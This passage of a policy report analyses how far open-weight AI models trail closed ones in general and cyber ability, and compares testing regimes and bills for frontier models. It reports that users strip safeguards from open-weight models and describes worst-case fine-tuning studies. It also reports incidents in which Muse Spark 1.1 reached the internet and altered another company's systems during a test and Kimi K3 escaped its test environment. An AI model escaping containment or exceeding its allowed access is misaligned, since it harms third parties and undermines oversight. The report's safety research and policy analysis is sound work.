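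*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. The scores come from a general index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the open-weight lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

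Epoch AI averages the lag over every day of a period, so its figure includes the waiting time between open-weight releases. For January to May 2026, the average was four months. Epoch randomly redrew its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and applied a lenient rule that counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the redraws. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

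Epoch also found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag is shorter than that partly because other companies also advance the frontier, and partly because of the lenient rule.

Both methods probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and Epoch cites evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Closed developers also do not release some of their best models, so the true lag may be longer than any index shows.

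General indices are also a poor guide to a particular danger. Three months separated Kimi K3 from the closed models on Raschka's measure, but CAISI and AISI found a large gap when they tested its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

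CAISI had found something similar with DeepSeek in September 2025, when the best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. But the pattern did not hold for GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. In its full report, CAISI still judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

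AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag rests mainly on the same model, GLM-5.2. It matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, which puts it four months behind, but on the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

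| Evaluator | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General and cyber ability | 6 months in general, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, led among open models by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
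| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

Epoch's latest figure, from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November, about five months after the Anthropic model. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while open models had become more capable.

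### When an ability reaches open weights

Suppose a closed model crosses a cyber threshold in January 2027. The expected date for an open-weight model is that month plus the lag:

| Assumed lag | Basis | Open-weight model crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, on a general index | March 2027 |
| 4 months | CAISI on GLM-5.2; lower end of AISI's range | May 2027 |
| 7 months | Upper end of AISI's range and Epoch's cyber estimate | August 2027 |
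| 10 months | Upper end for private benchmarks | November 2027 |

A cyber threshold should use the cyber estimates, which narrow the answer to May to August. The same range would have worked reasonably well in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. A lag of four to seven months pointed to an open-weight equivalent between August and November. By September Z.AI had released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, but did not show that it fully matched Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but they also cite CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

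Such forecasts are less accurate when the forecaster assumes the gap will close. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used a similar look-back measure to predict that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*). On that day, Raschka still found a three-month gap.

Defenders lose part of the lag while evaluators confirm that the closed model has crossed the threshold and warn people. If this takes two months, a seven-month lag leaves five months to prepare and a four-month lag leaves two. A developer can give defenders more time by reporting the result as soon as it sees it in an internal model, before release.

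Access would also continue to widen after that date. The first open-weight model to cross a threshold may need a rack of expensive chips, but Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A police force or hospital that expects only well-equipped attackers in May 2027 might have to expect many more attackers by early 2028.

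### Where the tests fall short

A compute threshold can apply before training begins, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. The developer of a closed model can test unfinished versions and still withhold the final one. But a government that wants to test a foreign open-weight model may not get access until the weights are public. For example, AISI planned to run its full cyber tests on Kimi K3 after the weights were released, which was too late to affect the release, though the results could still help defenders.

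Tests can also understate ability. In research summarised in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure for the same model rose to 10.5 hours. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold therefore has a reason to test with a small budget, so a threshold has little effect unless the rule specifies the budget.

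Price also matters. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. However, the results may overstate the danger to well-protected companies, which have active defenders that the simulated networks lacked.

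A test stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it, because two models that both score 98 per cent may differ greatly on harder tasks. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* uses different benchmarks for different periods and sets each period's best result to 100, so its comparisons across years are rough. Legislators who wrote a particular score into law would face the same problem within a year or two. Evaluators can build harder tests, as AISI has done, but somebody then has to decide which score on the new test indicates the same danger as the old threshold.

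Even two current indices can rank a model differently. Raschka's index put K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index from the same tester, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. A relative threshold could cover the model or miss it depending on which index the law named.

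Scientific evidence can narrow the choice of threshold but can't settle it. Anthropic's biology trial produced a ratio of 2.5, but the data can't determine whether the limit should be 2 or 5. That depends on how many people might try to build a weapon, how many would fail without help, and how much risk the public should bear in return for a useful model. If the developer chooses the threshold, it judges its own product. If an official chooses it in secret, outsiders can't tell whether it reflects danger, caution or politics. If a regulator chooses and publishes it, others can challenge it, but developers also learn exactly what to stay below.

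### The cost of a missed threshold

All these errors matter more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has released. Suppose a developer wrongly judges a model safe and discovers the mistake after two months. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it and end most of the exposure. If it is open, the exposure lasts until defenders have dealt with what the model can do, which might take two years. At the same monthly rate of harm, the open release does 12 times as much damage. To keep expected harm equal, the developer would have to accept a chance of error for the open release only a twelfth as large as for the closed one.

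In practice, that means a lower threshold or a wider safety margin. A larger token budget more than tripled the length of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex completed, so a developer that wants to keep a model under ten hours should worry when tests show three. A closed developer can wait for better evidence while it watches how people use the model.

In October, Epoch researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond by shipping its fixes faster, but Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, could not withdraw the model.

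Supporters of open release reply, with good reason, that the calculation should count only marginal risk. If another developer publishes an equally capable model three months later, the first developer's mistake adds three months of exposure instead of two years, and the ratio falls from 12 to 1.5. On this view, the strictest threshold should apply to the most capable open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index when its weights came out, while K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, scored 337. Publishing Ergo probably added little risk, unless it is better than K3.1 Pro at something dangerous that the index does not measure.

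The reply assumes that a rival will publish anyway, so it is weaker for the leader. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI can each say this about the others. If they all do, none of them waits, even when all of them would prefer to wait until defenders are ready.

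## Who must be tested, by whom and with what consequence

A threshold determines which models or developers a rule covers. If the rule requires testing, lawmakers must also decide when the testing happens, who does it, what access the testers get, what the public learns and whether a bad result can stop release. Depending on these choices, a testing law can prevent a developer from publishing a dangerous model or let the developer publish it on schedule.

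### Five choices in a testing rule

Evaluators can test a model during training, before the developer's own staff start using it, before public release or afterwards. An open-weight model can have two release dates, one for access through the developer's services and one for the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own services up to 11 days before it published the weights. A rule that requires testing before "release" could mean either date, but only a test that ends before the weights are published can affect whether people can download them.

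**Testers.** A developer testing its own model knows it best but has the strongest interest in a good result. A private firm paid by the developer shares some of that interest because it wants to be hired again. Government evaluators do not depend on fees and can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, but they answer to politicians.

**Access.** Evaluators who use the ordinary API test the same filtered model that customers use. They learn more if they can test a version without safeguards, read the developer's test records and interview staff. They need this access most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

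Outsiders can check a safety test's result only if they can read how the testers got it. But a full account of how a model helped build an exploit would also help attackers, so most proposals call for publishing only a summary or a redacted report.

A bad test result may lead to nothing, embarrassment, a fine or a ban on release. A fine gives the developer of a closed model a reason to withdraw or repair it. A fine does much less once a developer has published a model's weights, because copies stay in circulation. The power to block release therefore matters more for open-weight models.

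The table compares the main regimes and proposals. A dash means that public summaries leave the point open.

| Regime or proposal | When | Who tests | Access | What the public sees | Can a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Before and after release | CAISI | Major new models | No duty to publish | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Federal agencies, led by the NSA | The unreleased model | Nothing; the benchmarks are classified | Not formally |
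| White House accord (voluntary) | Continuously | Company staff and an outside auditor | — | Reports go to a board committee | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Before and after release | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | The Commission can demand access, including to source code | Summaries in some cases | Yes, within the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Before release | The developer | None for officials | The company's safety framework and a report on each model | No; fines for breaking the reporting rules |
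| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Before release, then continuously for the largest companies | The developer, an annual auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | Records, staff and systems | A report on each model and a redacted audit | The verifier recommends corrections |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | — | Independent verifiers | — | — | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators | From inside the company | — | Yes |
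| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verifiers | — | — | Yes; release needs approval |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Before release | Private assessors, with a role for CAISI | — | — | No |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | During development and before release | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | From inside the company | — | Yes, and it can stop training |

### Voluntary testing in the United States

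CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Early agreements between its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public results or include every frontier developer. CAISI made further agreements in May 2026, but developers can still decline.

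Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber benchmarks, added a second voluntary process. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids, receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that officials may share their assessments with developers as they see fit.

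Developers are formally free to decline the review. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. But MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention. The administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models in June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

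On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a further set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

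The accord had no dates until December, when the companies undertook to form a safety monitoring team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January and aim to hold the first board review by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies choose their own auditors and write the standards that the auditors check. Amazon, which makes the leading American open-weight model, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

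Critics want the law to require the same steps. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to.

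### Binding rules in Europe and the states

The EU already requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and to reduce the risks it finds. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how. A company that signs it sends the Commission a report on the model before putting it on the market and, with some exceptions, brings in outside evaluators. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

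Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to developers outside the EU, so they would cover Kimi K3 if its training compute passed the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could then stop European companies from selling access to K3, but it could not retrieve weights that had already been released.

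American states require much less. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and, when they release a model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model that the company admits in its report is risky, unless the release breaks another law or the company's own framework. This kind of law relies on companies caring about their reputations, so it may restrain Google more than a start-up that wants attention.

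### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill's forerunner, the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought the override made it worse than nothing. The sponsors then turned the draft's core, oversight of frontier developers, into a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

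As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to publish a report on or before the day it releases a model. The report must include the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under the company's framework. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

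A large frontier developer must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted records, though the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

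This audit cannot show whether the framework is adequate, because a company could pass by fully following a lax one. The bill therefore requires the very largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization" as well. The verifier holds a licence from the Commerce Department, has access to staff and systems, and judges whether the company's precautions are adequate. At least every six months, it sends a report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften the findings first. The verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the company failed to act.

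A model meets the bill's standard for adequacy if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year, which the benefits of a popular model could easily outweigh. At one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

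The bill also addresses marginal risk by excluding risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could excuse its model's answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to another model such as Kimi K3. This would prevent developers from using each release to justify the next. However, the definition's weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available. Congress would need to settle which clause prevails.

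Verification would also start slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence. Even if everyone met the deadlines, the requirement would begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Proposals with a power to block release

By December 2026 Congress had three proposals that would go further. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues:

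- **The revised FRONTIER Act** keeps the independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed others. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve.
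- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, relies on independent verifiers but requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.

When the evidence is unclear, the choice between a power to block and a duty to obtain approval determines who must make the case. In Anthropic's biology trial, the model's help could have multiplied scores by anything from 1.3 to 6.3. An official with a power to block would have to justify stopping the model on that evidence, while under an approval system the developer would have to persuade the official to let it through. An approval system suits open weights better in one respect, because the official cannot correct a mistaken approval. But it also lets a cautious or overworked office easily stop releases by doing nothing.

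Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model on the day of signing would reach open-weight models 11 to 14 months before those measures applied. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act became law, but the government's testing system would not yet be in place.

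The companies' plans also differ on this question. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make tests mandatory without giving the government a veto. It relies instead on liability for severe harm, and passing the tests would not give a company blanket protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint, objects that OpenAI states this liability as a single principle, without the workable standard on which the rest depends. Liability would be weakest against a small open-weight developer, which might go bankrupt long before paying for a billion-dollar disaster.

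Anthropic's published proposals have shifted. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training.

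Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. It could update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law, and its members would know the technology. But established companies could write standards that favor themselves, and Moonshot would not have to follow them unless a government gave them legal force.

### When publishing weights calls for a new assessment

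Suppose OpenAI sold access to a closed frontier model for six months and then decided to publish its weights. The model would be the same, but the July FRONTIER Act could treat the decision as a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are offering a new way to fine-tune the model, adding a feature, and "releasing a model weight". If it did apply, OpenAI would have to publish a new report no later than the day it released the weights.

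The clause corrects a weakness in rules that require testing only once per model. OpenAI might have judged the hosted version safe because of its filters and account checks, which would not protect the downloaded version. A second assessment would have to account for their absence. The clause also treats a new fine-tuning service the same way, so it does not single out open developers.

The rule is still mild. It lists publishing weights only as an example of a change that counts, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the criteria. The developer would not need permission or have to wait for anyone to read the report. The rule also covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, which excludes gpt-oss-120b and very probably Kimi K3. A frontier model whose weights were published at launch would need a report anyway, because it would be new.

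Other duties in the bill are less suited to open-weight models. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. The developer of a closed model may find an incident in its logs, but an open-weight developer may learn of an attack only from the news, if at all.

### The federal review's treatment of open weights

In early August 2026 The Next Web reported that the federal cyber review would not cover open-source models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed that the exemption also covers open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described a narrower exemption, covering only models made by US companies. The difference matters little in practice, since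 Chinese developers are unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA.

The policy may have changed within days. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), relaying a Wired report, described White House plans to include open models once they reached frontier-level ability. It is unclear whether officials carried out the plan. They finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not released it, and it was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

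Supporters of the exclusion argue that open models still trailed the best American closed ones, so a review of the strongest models could reasonably start with the closed ones. They also argue that a month's wait would burden the small companies that many people hope will offer an American alternative to Kimi and Qwen. The government can already download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, as CAISI did with K3. And because users can remove a model's safeguards, testing the version the developer submits may reveal little about the version a criminal runs. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese models, which in his view "overshot its mark".

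MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the decision to publish weights has no bearing on whether a model needs testing. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, it got onto the internet through an outside testing company's configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after customers gained access to the model. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The exclusion would then have exempted that version from the review, even though Meta would have less control over it after release. MacCarthy adds that security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

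His answer to the point about removable safeguards is weaker. He replies that people can also strip the protections from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. But fine-tuning a closed model usually happens on the developer's service, where the developer can refuse the job or close the account, and distillation produces a different and usually weaker model. A better reply is that the federal review measures hacking ability. Officials would want to know whether a model can break into networks, even if it normally refuses to, because they could use the time before release to warn likely victims.

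MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail testing and to make compliance a condition of selling in the United States. He accepts that these rules would not reach offshore facilities and foreign users without international cooperation, above all with China. He argues that exempting open models gives away leverage in negotiating that cooperation, because it lets Chinese developers enter the American market without meeting any safety condition.

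The exclusion probably did little harm in 2026. Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind the best closed models when it came out, and the open models closer to the frontier were Chinese, so a voluntary American review would not have covered them. The exclusion would do more harm if Meta or another American company published weights near the frontier. The plan that Wired reported bases coverage on ability, so it would cover such a model without burdening developers of weaker ones.

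### Cost and delay

Opponents of mandatory testing say that it costs too much, especially for small developers. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on the size of the training run. AISI's most expensive attempt on a simulated network cost about $85, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $85,000. Staff would cost more, at $1 million for 20 specialists working on a model for two months, if each costs $300,000 a year including overheads. The total is less than 1 per cent of the $140 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP might cost, but about a fifth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final run.

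Testing would therefore be cheap for companies above the American thresholds but could ruin a young company just below them. Lawmakers who lower the thresholds to cover more open-weight models would have to choose a cheaper first test or use public money to pay for testing. A short automated screen could identify the few models that need two months of expert work.

The effect of delay is harder to estimate. Moonshot has typically left six months between major releases, and a 30-day wait would take up a sixth of that. If only American developers had to wait, Chinese open-weight models would gain a month on them with each release. Evaluators can avoid some of the delay by testing unfinished versions while training continues, but the final version may behave differently and need another check. The executive order limits the wait to 30 days, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline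 for telling a developer whether its model qualifies, so the wait could start late.

Supporters of a waiting period reply that the month gives software makers time to prepare for attacks. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, and a month's warning would have given Mozilla time to speed up its updates. But this argument holds only if the evaluators warn software makers, because a secret test with no warning delays the developer by a month without protecting anyone.

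### Whether there are enough evaluators

The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary argues that OpenAI's testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. The agency would need enough people and tools to test every frontier model as it is released. If it fell behind, it would have to let models through without adequate testing or delay them.

If each release takes 20 specialists two months to test, as assumed above, testing five frontier developers with four important releases a year each would require roughly 67 full-time specialists. Eight open-weight developers with two releases each would require another 53. At $300,000 each, the 120 specialists would cost about $36 million a year. For the 2026 budget year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, and Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional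 Research Service. CAISI would therefore need a budget several times larger, but still only about a quarter of the price of one large training run.

Hiring qualified testers is probably harder than funding the tests. Few specialists can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or attack a well-defended network, and AI companies pay them much more than the government does. Private verifiers would have to recruit from the same small group. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry, where most of the relevant experience is. It would also ease the problem by letting verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

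Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to produce better methods than a single agency would. It could also produce easier tests, because the developer chooses which verifier to hire. The threat of losing a licence discourages this, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The institute's commentary suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to cover, government evaluators might be faster and more independent. That argument weakens if the law also covers open-weight developers, who are more numerous and release models at shorter notice.

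### Political misuse

A government could also use its power to stop a release to punish a critic, favour a donor or force a company to change its model's answers about politics. Secrecy makes this harder to detect. Wilson Sonsini warns that developers can do little to challenge a decision under the executive order, because the record is classified and there is no published standard. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a left-right coalition that wants the framework published, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave big companies. This puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage, because they have to prepare without knowing what officials are looking for.

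Supporters of legislation answer that the present arrangement already has this fault. If officials are holding up models on unspecified criteria, as ARI complains, a law with public criteria would leave them less discretion. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to make its rules through public notice and comment. It would also let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules, so an administration friendly to a company could not quietly excuse it.

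Lawmakers could limit the danger further by setting a deadline for each decision, requiring written reasons and letting a court examine classified evidence in private. These protections work better for closed models than for open ones, because a court cannot undo the release of an open-weight model that officials approved as a favour. A mistaken refusal delays the developer, but a court can reverse it at any time.

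## Testing a model that anyone can modify

Safety tests normally examine the version of a model that the developer plans to release. This is not enough for an open-weight model, because users can change the weights, and anyone who wants to do harm will probably use a changed version. Developers of earlier open-weight models often supported a release by reporting how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these refusal rates describe only the released version.

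Users can remove a model's refusals with little money or expertise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people have published hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed. MacCarthy writes that removing them sometimes takes minutes. He describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, told a Chinese open-weight model modified in this way that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a virus. The model answered, which shows that it would assist with such a request, but not that its answer would have worked.

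### Willingness and ability

Someone with the weights can make a model more willing to help and can also try to make it better at the harmful task. A tester therefore wants to know:

worst-case ability = the highest score of any version that a given attacker could make

No tester can try every modified version of a model, so the highest score found is only a lower bound on what a modified version could score. Tse and colleagues accept this, and call tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their view carries some weight because the group includes an open-weight developer.

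The answer also depends on the attacker. A teenager might do no more than download a version someone else has altered, while a state laboratory can run its own training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should describe the attackers they have in mind much more precisely. Otherwise, two evaluators could test the same model and disagree because one assumed a teenager and the other a state laboratory.

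### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

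They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then gave it further training with a web browser and specialist material. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 security puzzles and saved the professional-level ones for the final test.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, and with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

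The biology results showed that testing the released version can be misleading. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The altered version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data specifically to address that weakness.

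The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but not by much. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored on average about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The extra training barely helped with hacking. The altered model's gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and stopped too early, and the extra training did not fix these problems.

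OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's model card. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done in 2025, because few outsiders had better training methods than OpenAI. But its training sets were small and included no real software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. The researchers also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably understated what those models could do. This error is on the safer side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

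OpenAI also asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, but only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days were in scope. OpenAI listed some recommendations that it did not adopt. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, without external oversight, and compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing. METR's review only partly answers the complaint about oversight, since METR could advise OpenAI but not stop the release.

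Judging a new model only by the risk it adds to existing models is a serious problem, because each release raises the baseline and small increases in risk add up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

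### Later tests

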